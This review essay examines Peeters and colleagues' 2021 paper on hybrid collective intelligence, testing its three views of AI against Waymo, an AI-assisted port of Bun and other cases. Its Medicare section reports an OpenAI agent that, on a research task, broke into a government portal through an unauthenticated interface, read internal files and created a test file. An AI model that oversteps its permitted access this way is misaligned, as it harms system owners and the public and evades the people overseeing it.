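# "Hybrid collective intelligence in a human–AI society": the 2021 paper by Peeters, van Diggelen, Neerincx and colleagues

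## The paper and its three views of AI

*Hybrid collective intelligence in a human–AI society* (2021), by Peeters, van Diggelen, Neerincx and colleagues, is about the place of artificial intelligence (AI) in human society and how engineers should design AI. The authors sort the debate on AI into three views, which differ over whether "true intelligence" lies in machines, in human beings, or in groups of both. They conclude that designers do not have to pick one. They use "hybrid collective intelligence" to mean both the intelligent behaviour of a group of people and AI systems and the design method they propose.

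The journal *AI & Society* published the paper online in June 2020 and in print in 2021 (volume 36, issue 1, pages 217–238). In the paper, labelled "Open Forum", the authors make an argument and survey existing applications of AI, but report no experiment of their own. The Dutch Ministry of Defence funded the work through an exploratory research programme, in a project called "Human-AI Teaming".

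All seven authors worked at TNO, the Dutch organisation for applied scientific research. Mark Neerincx, the fifth author, is a principal scientist there and professor of human-centred computing at Delft University of Technology. His TNO profile lists the paper among his four top publications and describes his research aim as AI that can reason about its own reasoning and learning, fits the needs of particular people and groups, and keeps learning together with them for life.

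Peeters and colleagues define each view by a short list of tenets, fourteen in all. They label the tenets T for the technology-centric view, H for the human-centric view and C for the collective-intelligence view.

| Tenet | In paraphrase |
|---|---|
| T1 | AI, once it is developed enough, can solve any problem. |
| T2 | AI may create new problems, and AI can solve those too. |
| T3 | The more AI matures, the less it needs interaction with users. |
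| T4 | Today's AI has reached only a fraction of its potential. |
| T5 | AI has vastly more potential than human intelligence. |
| H1 | AI has only part of human cognition, too little for many real-world problems. |
| H2 | AI's abilities will stay relatively limited for the foreseeable future. |
| H3 | More AI cannot solve the problems that AI causes. |
| H4 | AI often creates new problems for human well-being, which is a reason to reconsider using it. |
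| H5 | AI is useful for supporting people and will never act without human involvement. |
| C1 | Researchers should study intelligence in groups of people and machines working together, not in single members. |
| C2 | The way to make a system more intelligent is to improve the interaction between its parts, not the parts. |
| C3 | Human and artificial intelligence are both very shallow in isolation. |
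| C4 | No AI is an island: every AI system must at some point interact with people. |

### The technology-centric view

People who hold the technology-centric view expect that only mature, general AI systems will eventually have true intelligence. Biology limits how much a person can remember and reason about, and they see almost no such limit for computers. This optimism also leads to their greatest worry, which is that an AI able to do any intellectual task a person can do could redesign itself to be even more intelligent and end up making decisions that nobody understands. Researchers call such a system a superintelligence. Adherents disagree about what would follow, and the predictions that Peeters and colleagues collect range from safer transport and space colonies to mass unemployment and human extinction.

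Peeters and colleagues find the same outlook, stated more openly, in the debate on climate change, where techno-centrists back electric cars and carbon capture but see little point in asking people to fly less or eat less meat. T2 is the same attitude applied to AI.

Techno-centrists start from human error. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman showed that people decide by rules of thumb that can cause serious errors, and fatigue, stress, a small working memory and social pressure make things worse. A machine, they argue, has none of these weaknesses of its own but can acquire them from people. People choose which data a system learns from (selection bias), attach the labels it learns to reproduce (label bias), and decide how it will generalise from old cases to new ones (inductive bias). Techno-centrists therefore want to keep people as far as possible from the machine's decisions. They also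 argue that once an AI does better than any person, someone who steps in can only slow it down or spoil the result, and at some point will no longer be able to follow its reasoning. They conclude that designers should take people out of the loop and build the safeguard into the machine, for instance as an ethical goal for it to pursue.

Both arguments have gaps. All three kinds of bias enter while people are building the system, so keeping people out of its later decisions leaves the bias in place and removes someone who might have noticed it. The performance argument overlooks that an AI can beat people on average and still fail in cases that a person would get right. A person who can recognize those cases improves the result by stepping in. Only experiments can settle whether people can recognize them.

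### The human-centric view

Human-centrists believe that true intelligence belongs to humans and perhaps to other intelligent living creatures. They see AI as a tool that can take over dirty, dull or dangerous work and help people reach their potential, but that inherently lacks essential human qualities such as empathy and moral reasoning. They most fear technology whose designers have overlooked humankind's social nature. They ask what happens to people's sense of meaning when machines do the work, and to human responsibility when machines make the decisions.

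The human-centred view has wide institutional support. Ryan (2024), in *We're only human after all*, reports that at least 27 universities have a lab, institute or research centre for human-centred AI. He also notes that the European Union's expert group on AI ethics wrote that AI should be "human-centric", and that the EU's AI Act builds on that approach.

The human-centric view draws on an old idea in engineering. In 1951 Paul Fitts published a list of what people do better and what machines do better, as a guide to dividing work between them. Researchers have criticised the list for decades, but it persists. Human-centrists now make a similar argument based on the brittleness of AI systems, which work well in the environments where they learned but break down when they meet something unfamiliar. Human experts are specialists too, but they adapt better to new situations. Since real environments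 are messy and full of things no designer foresaw, human-centrists conclude that people should stay in control to make up for the machine's rigidity.

Peeters and colleagues take their moral argument from the Dutch peace organisation PAX, which holds that no machine should ever decide over life and death, because such a decision goes against human dignity and cannot be captured in an algorithm. "Outsourcing this decision would mean outsourcing morality," PAX writes. Engineers could in principle answer the brittleness argument by building sturdier systems, but the moral objection would remain however well the systems performed, because PAX objects to a machine making the decision at all.

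Human-centrists also reply to the charge of human bias. They say that rules of thumb were never meant to be optimal, and that many famous biases come from laboratory puzzles unfamiliar to the participants. The paper's example is a card task. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and participants must check the rule that a card with a vowel has an odd number on its back. Only a vowel paired with an even number breaks the rule, so they need to turn over the cards showing a vowel and those showing an even number. People often get this wrong. They do much better on a task with the same logical form but familiar content, in which each card stands for a person in a bar, with a drink on one side and an age on the other, and the rule is that nobody under a certain age may drink alcohol. Here they check the alcohol drinkers and the young. Human-centrists add that researchers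 often score people against formal logic or Bayesian statistics (the mathematics of updating probabilities on new evidence), which may be the wrong standard for everyday reasoning.

The card task does show that some errors depend on how an experimenter frames the problem, but Peeters and colleagues report that familiar wording has "invariably" removed or greatly weakened such biases. One task about one kind of rule is too little evidence for so broad a claim, and it has no bearing on fatigue, stress or limited memory, which were also on the techno-centrists' list. The human-centrists' other point is stronger. The neural networks of the time learned from large sets of examples labelled by people, and so they reproduced people's prejudices about race, gender and sexual orientation. Replacing human judgement with such a network would therefore not remove those prejudices.

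### The collective-intelligence view

Researchers first used the term "collective intelligence" for groups of people, and more recently have included AI systems in those groups. Peeters and colleagues trace the field back to Francis Galton's weight-guessing contest. On this view, each member alone has very little intelligence, and true intelligence arises only when many members work together over long periods. The fear associated with this view is that technology creates system-wide problems that are hard to see or control.

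Support for C3 comes from *The Knowledge Illusion*, by the cognitive scientists Steven Sloman and Philip Fernbach. They argue that people understand most things only shallowly and rely on what others know, mostly without noticing, and so overrate their own understanding. The internet has strengthened this habit. Peeters and colleagues extend the point to AI, arguing that people easily mistake a system's answer for their own thought. Their example is automated coaching software that selects options and tailors them to each user. People who mistake the software's suggestions for their own free choices are easy to steer, and a widely used program could steer many people at once, even if its makers meant well.

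Their other main example is the sharing of public-health data, on which van Panhuis and colleagues published a systematic review in 2014. Everyone gains if health institutions pool their data, because knowledge about diseases and treatments grows faster. Yet an institution may hold back because critics could use its data to shame it for lagging behind, or because a bigger competitor could profit from the data first. A country may fear losing tourism and trade if it reports an epidemic. Privacy law, copyright, distrust of the recipient and the suspicion that the other side will share nothing in return also discourage sharing. No party is behaving foolishly, but the result is bad for all of them. Studying only one hospital or one computer system would not reveal the cause.

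This is a good argument for C1, the advice to look at the group, but it gives less support to the rest of the view. The data-sharing case involves no AI, and an economist would explain it by incentives, without any theory of where intelligence lies. Neither example shows that better interaction improves a system more than better parts do, which is the claim in C2.

Peeters and colleagues distinguish four scales at which collective intelligence can appear. The smallest is a pair, such as a doctor and a decision-support program working out a diagnosis. The next is a team, such as several operators, a leader and a swarm of drones protecting a village under attack. Several teams can form an organisation, as when search-and-rescue crews in a disaster area take orders from one control centre. The largest is society, where many systems interact and produce emergent effects, which nobody can trace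 to a single member. Examples include disrupted traffic and discrimination against whole groups of people.

### Why the authors decline to choose

Peeters and colleagues look at seven areas in which people already used AI, from board games to weapons, and conclude that the three camps are mostly talking about different things. Techno-centrists draw their best evidence from closed worlds with fixed rules, above all games. Human-centrists think of open, poorly structured settings, where people have to supply data, goals and interpretation. Supporters of the collective-intelligence view look at networks so large that a change in one place spreads to many others. Anyone who adopted only one view would therefore overlook much of what AI does.

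The camps also describe the same system at different levels of abstraction. A robot may explore a building alone for an hour, but somebody gave it the task, and some organisation wanted the task done. A description that covers more of the system or a longer period includes these people. On this reading, even techno-centrists accept that people are always involved, and they differ from the others only in thinking that this happens mainly during design and training rather than throughout the system's life. Peeters and colleagues add that human and artificial intelligence do not lie on one scale, and that people and AI should count as team members with largely complementary abilities. They recommend choosing a view to suit the purpose, but observe that the choice tends to depend on who is on the development team.

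This is sensible advice for designers, but it settles less of the original dispute than the authors suggest, because some tenets contradict each other about the same thing at the same level. T2 and H3 are opposite positions on whether AI can solve the problems it causes. If it can solve some and not others, both tenets are wrong as stated, and reframing them doesn't make either one right. H2 is a forecast of limits, which is hard to reconcile with T4 and T5. The definitions also conflict, since each view places true intelligence "only" in its own location. A designer can borrow methods from all three views, but first has to drop the word "only" from their definitions.

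The settlement may also not be entirely neutral. The claim that people and machines are complementary members of a team is the collective-intelligence view, or very close to it. A convinced techno-centrist would reply that the abilities are complementary only for now, and Peeters and colleagues themselves write that human and AI capabilities differ fundamentally "for the moment".

### Problems with the classification

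The technology-centric view, as Peeters and colleagues define it, includes people who want opposite things. Some fear superintelligence and call for safeguards, while others expect AI to deal with humanity's dangers, including those AI creates. Both groups accept T4 and T5, the tenets about AI's potential, but they divide over T2, because someone who fears losing control of a superintelligence has good reason to doubt that more AI will solve the problem. That person may well agree with H4 that the dangers are grounds for holding the technology back. Peeters and colleagues mention the disagreement but treat it as a difference of mood within one camp, although it is probably the main division over what to build. The difficulty of separating the views also shows in their citations, since they cite the computer scientist Stuart Russell when describing both the technology-centric view and the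 human-centric one.

The human-centric view combines the value that AI should serve people and not replace them with the forecast, in H1 and H2, that AI will remain too limited to replace them anyway. H5 states both in a single sentence, but a person can hold one without the other. Someone may expect machines to surpass people in almost everything and, for that reason, insist that machines remain in people's service. An employer may think AI is mediocre and still replace staff with it because it is cheap. The distinction matters for any test of the view because progress in AI can refute the forecast without refuting the value.

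The positions mix easily, as *A Research Agenda for Hybrid Intelligence* shows. Neerincx co-wrote it in the same summer with Akata, Balliet and colleagues (2020), a group of 26 researchers at mostly Dutch universities. They define hybrid intelligence as a combination of human and machine intelligence that augments people instead of replacing them and reaches goals that neither could reach alone. This definition includes the human-centric value, though they admit that AI already surpassed people in many tasks. They start from human failings that a techno-centrist would recognise, such as poor handling of probabilities, short-term thinking and favouritism towards one's own group, and they want machines to challenge people's thinking but not to rule. Their four-part agenda is that AI should work in synergy with people, adapt to them and to its surroundings, behave responsibly, and be able to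 explain itself. The TNO paper is less committed to one view, and the choice there depends on purpose and context.

C4 has a different weakness in that almost nothing could count against it. If giving a robot its task is enough to make it interact with people, then every AI satisfies the tenet, so it cannot help anyone choose between two designs.

Peeters and colleagues partly answer this by describing "roughly" three views and saying that not everyone will fit one of them. The classification is still useful for sorting arguments, even if some people hold parts of more than one view. It is less useful for predicting what a given person will want done, because someone can accept one tenet of a view without accepting the others.

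### Two challenges from outside

Halpin (2025), in *Artificial intelligence versus collective intelligence*, published in the same journal, rejects the idea that the two can merge. He argues that AI research took its picture of the mind as a self-sufficient individual from Locke and Kant, and set out to automate it. He links this project, through the work of the AI pioneer Herbert Simon, to a wider programme for perfecting capitalism. He thinks neural networks kept the individual as the seat of intelligence. Large language models (the systems behind today's chatbots) do not fit that picture, because they are statistical models of what many people have written on the Web. The intelligence in them comes from people and machines together. But for Halpin, the purpose of AI is to manage people and so keep existing power relations in place, and collective intelligence is the political alternative.

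Halpin's abstract does not mention the TNO paper, although both works claim the computing pioneers J. C. R. Licklider and Douglas Engelbart as ancestors. If he is right, the TNO paper's "harmonious merger" joins a tool of control to its own remedy. The paper suggests a partial reply. It discusses firms that seek dominance at everyone else's expense, and quotes the writer Douglas Rushkoff on the "small elite" that has taken charge of digital technology. It treats such outcomes as a warning to change the technology's design and how people use it, not as the fault of the technology itself. That answers Halpin where the harm was accidental, but his objection stands where a system's owners profit from the harm, because a better design method gives them no reason to adopt it.

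The other challenge comes from Olivia Guest, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University in Nijmegen. Guest (2026) argues in *What Does ‘Human-Centred AI’ Mean?* that all AI is human-centred, because none of it works without human thought. She redefines AI as a relationship that exists wherever an artefact appears to take over some of people's cognitive labour. An abacus can qualify, and so can an alarm clock, which replaced the "knocker-upper" whom British workers once paid to wake them. She classifies these relationships by their effect on people: replacement leaves human skill as it was, enhancement adds to it, and displacement destroys it while hiding the labour of others. The same device can belong to different categories depending on who uses it. An adult who knows arithmetic loses almost nothing by using a calculator, but a child who uses one before learning to add may never learn.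 In her account, modern systems conceal a great deal of labour, including that of badly paid workers who refine a chatbot's output.

Guest (2025) does not cite the TNO paper, but her argument bears on it. If every AI depends on people, the human-centric view cannot be one option among three, and the part of H5 about AI never acting without human involvement is true of all AI, whatever its designers intend. Peeters and colleagues could accept much of this, since they also say that people are always involved at some stage and that the real disagreement is about which one. But they do not ask, as Guest does, whether the involvement leaves people more or less able. Her answers are less careful than her method. She uses the calculator to show that the verdict depends on who uses a device and for what, but then classes language models for essay writing, image generators and companion chatbots as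 displacement in every case. She does not ask whether a practised writer using a language model is in the same position as the child with the calculator.

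## What deployed AI systems show about the three views

Peeters and colleagues check their fourteen tenets against AI systems in use around 2020. They survey seven areas of application, then give the evidence for and against each tenet. They present the results in three tables, one for each view.

| Area | What AI was doing | A problem they mention |
|---|---|---|
| Games | AlphaGo beat a leading Go player in 2016, and Libratus beat four top poker players in 2017 | None |
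| Conversational assistants | Siri, Alexa and others answered questions and followed spoken orders | Alexa recorded a private conversation and sent it to a random contact |
| Cars | Cars steered and braked while the driver kept watch | Programmers may have to decide whom a car hits when it cannot avoid a collision |
| Media | Programs chose people's news and music, and wrote some of it | News feeds that confirm what readers already believe, and fake videos |
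| Finance | Programs traded shares, detected fraud and vetted customers | High-speed trading can destabilise a market, as in the "flash crash" of 2010 |
| Logistics and decision support | Programs planned routes, read medical scans and ranked job applicants | Route planners disrupt local roads, and hiring software repeats an old preference for men |
| Robots and swarms | Robots helped with surgery, rescue work and missile defence | Some drones can find and attack a target by themselves |

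### One tenet from each view

T3 holds that AI needs less interaction with users as it matures. The evidence for it comes from Go and chess. DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero learned Go purely by playing against itself and then beat the original AlphaGo, which had learned faster but played worse because it trained on games between people. For some years after the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, a person with a computer could still beat the best computer playing alone, but today's programs beat any such pair. Peeters and colleagues argue against T3 by pointing to the strong demand for explainable AI in decision support, where users want to see the reasons behind a program's advice. They take this as a sign that interaction will change rather than disappear.

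The two pieces of evidence are hardly comparable, because nobody has to act on AlphaGo Zero's moves or answer for them, whereas a doctor has to answer for a treatment that a program suggested. The amount of interaction a system needs seems to depend at least as much on who is responsible for the result as on how mature the AI is.

The main evidence for H5, the tenet that AI supports people and never acts without them, was that self-driving cars still needed a driver who could take over. Peeters and colleagues add that voice assistants rely on services such as Wikipedia, which people write, and that media and logistics systems learn from data that people produce. The evidence against H5 is again game-playing AI that taught itself, although they note that people still supplied the rules and a little knowledge of the game. "Involvement" here covers very different roles. The driver can grab the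 wheel and prevent an accident, but the programmer who types in the rules of Go and the Wikipedia author who has never heard of the assistant cannot.

C1 is the advice to study groups of people and machines instead of single members. Peeters and colleagues support it with examples of unforeseen effects that appear only at the level of the whole system. Navigation apps such as Waze send many cars through local streets, and the scheduling software of Uber and Deliveroo has led workers to protest that the companies exploit them. Peeters and colleagues also give a point against C1, which is that engineers can find and repair some problems within one system, such as bugs, missing knowledge or faulty reasoning rules.

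To tell these apart, it helps to ask whether repairing one component would have prevented the harm. A navigation app can give every driver good advice and still clog a neighbourhood, and studying one trip would not reveal this. The Deliveroo case is less convincing because, although the harm is widespread, one company decides what its software optimises and could change it.

### Finite and infinite games

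The evidence is mixed because the technology-centric view does well in finite games and badly in tasks that are more like infinite games. Peeters and colleagues borrow this distinction from the writer James Carse. A finite game, such as chess, has fixed rules and a clear winner. In an infinite game, many players pursue different aims and change the rules by agreement as they play, with no clear division between winners and losers.

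This explains the pattern well, but many valuable tasks lie somewhere between the two. A taxi drives among strangers on a public road, but its destination and most of the rules are known. A large programming job has countless acceptable solutions, but a computer can check many of the properties that a good one must have. In 2020 such tasks still seemed to need people. Under T5, Peeters and colleagues wrote that "none of these AI systems is capable of performing the whole task", because people still had to interpret results, handle rare events and combine information from different sources. By late 2026, some AI systems could perform the whole task.

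### Waymo's driverless taxis

The car industry grades automation by levels. At level 2, the car steers and brakes while the driver watches. At level 3, the driver may look away but must take over when the car alerts them. At level 4, the car needs no driver, but only in certain areas and conditions. Peeters and colleagues reported that several companies, including the American robotaxi company Waymo, expected level 4 within five years. Waymo's cars now provide more than half a million driverless rides a week, as Sataua reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, the company reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than for comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths.

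A separate study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo vehicles crash less often than human drivers. Over roughly 50 million miles, it found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a difference of 68%, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The difference varied widely by city, from 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles to only 35% in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026).

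On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, another tried to get around Highway Patrol cars holding back traffic. Six days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets. The incidents caused no collisions or injuries, but similar ones had already led to a pause in May, and Sataua reports that the cars kept entering construction zones after Waymo took corrective action.

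The crash figures and the ban are compatible because Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on average but still fail in situations that most drivers would understand at a glance. A construction closure is a small example of the rules changing during play, and Peeters and colleagues thought people would remain necessary for such rare events. They were wrong that no system could do the whole task, since a city taxi ride is a whole task, but their argument about rare events still partly applies on the freeway.

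The evidence from Waymo on the tenets is mixed. It removes the best support for H5, which was that self-driving cars still needed drivers, and counts against H2, the forecast that AI would stay relatively limited. The construction zones support H1, on the gaps in AI's cognition. Waymo supports T3 if "users" means passengers, who have almost nothing to do. But Waymo also employs remote staff who can step in when a car has a problem, which is why Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua, "It is not autonomous driving." The crash figures therefore measure how well cars and staff work together, not how well the cars would do alone, and a supporter of the collective-intelligence view could fairly claim the service as an example.

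### The port of Bun

Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes another whole task. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a popular set of tools for building and running JavaScript programs, and works at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. In May 2026 he used Claude to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust, a language that prevents many of the memory errors Bun had kept running into. The job took 11 days and about $165,000 worth of AI use. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. Willison (2026) examined his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and found evidence that it was already running on the Rust version of Bun.

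Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy wrote each piece of code, and at least two others looked for mistakes in it. These reviewers saw the change but not the writer's reasoning. Sumner did a small but decisive part of the work. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate recurring patterns, tried the method on 3 of the 1,448 files, and then monitored the output for most of the 11 days. When he found a fault, he preferred to change the procedure that produced it rather than correct the code by hand. He also decided when the result was good enough to adopt. This is close to what Peeters and colleagues expected when they wrote that interaction would change rather than become obsolete. T3 is right about the amount of interaction per line of code, which fell to almost nothing.

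Unlike most work, the job had a ready-made definition of success. Bun already had more than 60,000 automatic tests, which make over a million separate checks and work whatever language Bun is written in. Sumner made sure the tests were running, and adopted the new code only when all of them passed. In Carse's terms, the tests turned an open-ended engineering job into something near a finite game. But they did not cover everything, and the port introduced 19 known faults. Bun's developers have since fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, a necessary step was inside a check. Zig runs such checks in every version of a program, but Rust omits this kind from the version users receive, so the step was omitted too.

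The port is also better evidence for the collective-intelligence view than most of the cases in the paper's own tables. About two minutes into the first full run, several copies of Claude began issuing commands that set aside or discarded unfinished changes. A lone programmer uses these commands all the time, but here many copies shared the same files and disrupted each other's work. Studying one copy on its own would not have revealed the problem, which supports C1. Sumner solved it with a rule about which commands the copies could use. That rule and the separation of writers from reviewers both improved how the parts worked together, as C2 recommends. But he was also using a new, stronger model, and at first he did not expect even that model to succeed. Nobody ran the old model with the new procedure, or the new model without it, so the port cannot show whether the model or the procedure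 mattered more.

It is more decisive about H3, which holds that more AI cannot solve the problems that AI causes. H3 is false at least for programming errors, because the reviewing copies caught errors that the writing copies had made, including one that would have freed the same piece of memory twice.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, choosing its own actions) broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, had been given the task of researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. After failing to get non-public data from another government institute, the agent found that the portal's server would carry out instructions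 sent through the public interface without a password. It read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records.

The human response took much longer. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs, but did not tell Services Australia, the responsible agency, until 10 September. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff first dealt with it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email was sent. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct implications minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", as reported in Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

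The break-in involved one agent and one insecure server, and repairing either would have prevented it. It was therefore not a collective effect, at least in the sense that Peeters and colleagues give to emergent effects, and it counts as evidence against C1. The delay is a better candidate for a collective effect, because it depended on how two organisations dealt with each other. Even so, each step has an identifiable owner, which makes the delay an ordinary organisational failure rather than something that arose from countless interactions. C1 is useful here if it means that investigators should look at the institutions as well as the AI. As worded, it implies that they should study the group and not the individual system, and investigators who did that would have missed the hole in the server.

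There were still real gaps at the level of society. *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that the breach exposed weaknesses in Australia's own cyber defences. It is also unclear whether the breach broke any Australian law, according to *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (ABC News, 2026). The government now plans a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report such incidents rapidly or for refusing independent checks of their models. This fits the spirit of H4, which treats harm as a reason to reconsider how people use AI. The cybersecurity minister, Tony Burke, also wants the government to use AI to find weaknesses before others do, which is almost identical to T2, so the government's response draws on both ideas.

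### How much weight selected cases can bear

Peeters and colleagues introduce their examples as "some of the major AI developments" but state no rule for choosing them. Major developments are mostly those that reached the news, so triumphs and scandals are overrepresented and ordinary software is underrepresented. Waymo, Bun and the Medicare breach have the same defect, since each became known because it was exceptional. Such cases can prove that something is possible but not how often it happens, and the claim in H4 that AI "often" creates new problems for well-being requires evidence of frequency.

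One case can also support opposite conclusions. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after a day, because Twitter users had fed it racist and misogynist slurs and it had begun to produce hateful messages. Peeters and colleagues list Tay in support of T2, as a teething problem, and in support of H3, as proof that AI lacks the understanding to tell acceptable input from abuse. The event can't show which of these opposite tenets is right, because the one it supports depends on how it is interpreted.

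The crash rates are better evidence because they cover every mile and include a comparison with human drivers. But Reimer points out that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so many of the recorded miles were driven by earlier versions of the system.

Some tenets are so sweeping that a single good case should be enough to refute them, and H3 was refuted this way. Others are harder to refute. T1, for example, says that AI can solve any problem "when sufficiently developed", so a believer can answer any failure by saying that the AI needs more development. The cell for evidence against C4, "No AI is an island", contains only "Idem", Latin for "the same". The cell beside it, for evidence in favour, describes voice assistants that depend on many other web services. That can hardly count equally for and against the tenet. It also concerns links between machines, while the paper explains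 C4 in terms of contact with people.

H5 is the easiest tenet to defend against counterexamples, because past involvement always counts. People trained the Medicare agent and gave it a task, so on a generous reading even a break-in that nobody had asked for did not happen "without human involvement". The tenet becomes testable if it means that a person can follow what the system is doing and stop it before it does harm. Sumner could do that during the port of Bun. Waymo's remote staff can do it some of the time, though they did not keep three cars out of a construction site. OpenAI's security team worked out what the agent had done only afterwards, from the records.

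## The proposal for designing AI at three levels, and a case study

Peeters and colleagues propose a design method with three parallel strands of development, one for the AI application, one for the team of people and machines that uses it, and one for society. They aim to plan from the start for needs such as stopping an AI system in time, which a person can do only if its designers have provided a way.

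### The three strands

At the application level, engineers follow the usual cycle of writing requirements, building a prototype and evaluating it, which they repeat until the system is fast, reliable and accurate enough on test data. They work mostly from the technology-centric view, though they need not accept all its tenets. Because they are responsible only for the program, they can get better results only by improving it. If the system keeps learning after release, they also have to keep checking it for selection, label and inductive bias.

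At the level of the human–agent team (one or more people and one or more AI systems working on a shared task), designers decide how the AI should interact with its users and train the users. The goals are cooperation and resilience, which here means that team members can take over each other's work when one breaks down. Peeters and colleagues draw on the human-centric view in advising designers to give the AI no more autonomy than it needs to perform well enough, so that people can predict it, control it and make up for its weaknesses. They also want designers to check the people in the team for bias.

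In this scheme, society consists of many such teams. Fairness, equality and sustainability are societal goals because no single person or program can have these properties alone. For example, even if a bank's program applies the same rule to every applicant, lending as a whole may still shut out a neighbourhood.

Each level affects the others. Peeters and colleagues point out that AI systems can change a society's culture, which changes the data the systems learn from, and so changes the systems. Suppose a loan program refuses most applicants from one district. Shops there close because they can't get credit, incomes fall, and the next batch of data makes the district look like an even worse risk. The bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it can't use its data to correct the mistake. Engineers who looked only at accuracy would see nothing wrong, because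 the program's predictions about the district would come true.

Peeters and colleagues acknowledge that such loops are too complicated to predict with certainty. Designers can reduce the bad consequences but cannot rule them out, especially when they do not know where people will use a system or when the system keeps learning during use, as Microsoft's chatbot Tay did.

### Three principles and four requirements

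The method has three design principles:

1. Designers must pursue goals from all three views at the same time.
2. They must keep doing so over the whole life of the product.
3. They must provide observability, predictability, explainability and directability (OPED) at the level of the AI, the team and society.

The four requirements apply to any "actor", human or machine. An actor is observable if it lets others see its status and what it knows about the team, the task and the surroundings. It is predictable if others can rely on its behaviour when they plan their own. It is explainable if it can give reasons for what it does, and directable if others can change what it is doing.

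Observability, predictability and directability come from *Coactive Design* (2014), by Matthew Johnson and colleagues, who proposed them as the main requirements for teamwork between people and machines. In coactive design, designers work out how people and machines depend on each other while they do a task together, and what each needs from the other, rather than dividing the work between them as Fitts's list does. Peeters and colleagues added explainability, drawing on earlier work led by Neerincx.

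### A loan application in twelve cells

Four requirements at three levels make twelve combinations, and a design has to satisfy each one in some way. Peeters and colleagues use the example of an AI system that assesses loan applications, but they work out only four of the combinations. In the grid below, the other eight entries illustrate what a complete answer might contain.

| Requirement | AI application | Human–agent team | Society |
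|---|---|---|---|
| Observability | The system shows the user that it is processing a request | The loan officer can see which cases the AI is unsure about (illustration) | Investigative journalists monitor AI systems for discrimination against minorities |
| Predictability | Applicants with the same finances get the same answer (illustration) | The AI passes every loan above an agreed sum to the officer (illustration) | Before using a new version, the bank estimates how it will change approvals in each district (illustration) |
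| Explainability | The system tells an applicant why it refused the loan | The AI shows the officer which facts counted most, and the officer records the reason for overruling it (illustration) | The bank explains to a regulator why refusal rates differ between groups (illustration) |
| Directability | An applicant can correct a wrong income figure and get a new assessment (illustration) | The officer can overrule the AI, and the AI can ask the officer for a missing document (illustration) | Journalists draw public attention to the problem |

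The paper gives no example of predictability and no examples at all for the team. The empty team column is odd, because Johnson and colleagues wrote their requirements for teams, and the TNO group had studied teams closely. Van Diggelen, Barnhoorn and colleagues (2019), three of whom also wrote the 2021 paper, describe AI teammates that decide which information a person needs, explain their choices and keep to work agreements, such as limits on what they may do alone. Their list of basic requirements also differs slightly, with "common ground" where the later list has observability. Common ground is what team members believe and know that the others believe too, which is harder to achieve because people can all see a warning light without agreeing on what it means.

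In the society column, the requirements no longer match their definitions. An observable actor is supposed to make its own status visible, but ProPublica, the American newsroom that Peeters and colleagues give as their example, has to find out what others have not disclosed. Publicity may shame a bank into changing its program, but this does not amount to directability because the bank still decides.

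Legal duties can do more. From December 2027, certain organisations will have to carry out a test before they use high-risk AI, as Monterie (2026) reports in *AP waarschuwt*. This test could give society some of the predictability missing from the paper's example. Human oversight of AI in lending and job applications will become compulsory the same month, according to Computable's *Nederlanders voelen zich verantwoordelijk voor oncontroleerbare AI-fouten* (2026). Oversight probably helps the team more than society, because a person reviewing applications one at a time can correct a bad decision but may not notice a pattern across thousands.

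### Where the method stops

Peeters and colleagues name goals but give no measures for them. For example, they don't specify how predictable a loan program must be or how large a difference in refusal rates is acceptable.

They also give no rule for conflicts between levels. Suppose postcodes help the program predict who will repay, but using them makes it refuse more people from poor districts. A designer who follows the first principle will consider both accuracy and fairness and still not know whether to use the postcodes.

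At the level of society, the paper relies on journalism and on "alignment experts", an idea taken from the European research project REELER. These intermediaries bring together the values of different groups and pass the results to designers. Peeters and colleagues note that such mechanisms are arising without coordination and argue that they should be "an integral part" of design. Alignment experts could be part of design, but journalists are a useful check largely because they are independent of the company they investigate, so the most a designer can do is give them access to the data they need.

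The paper reports no project in which anyone used the method, so there is no evidence that it leads to better systems than ordinary good practice. The authors acknowledge that the work is at an early stage, and call turning the three views into a coherent methodology "one of the major challenges for the coming decades".

As it stands, the grid is most useful as a list of questions. For instance, using the society column before the Medicare breach would have led OpenAI to ask who outside the company needs to hear about an incident, and how.

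### Meaningful human control

The nearest thing to a case study is a chapter by van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*. Three of its four authors, including Neerincx, also co-wrote the 2021 paper. The chapter defines meaningful human control as a condition in which humans are enabled to make all moral decisions and machines make none. A moral decision is any decision that affects human values, including life, privacy and safety.

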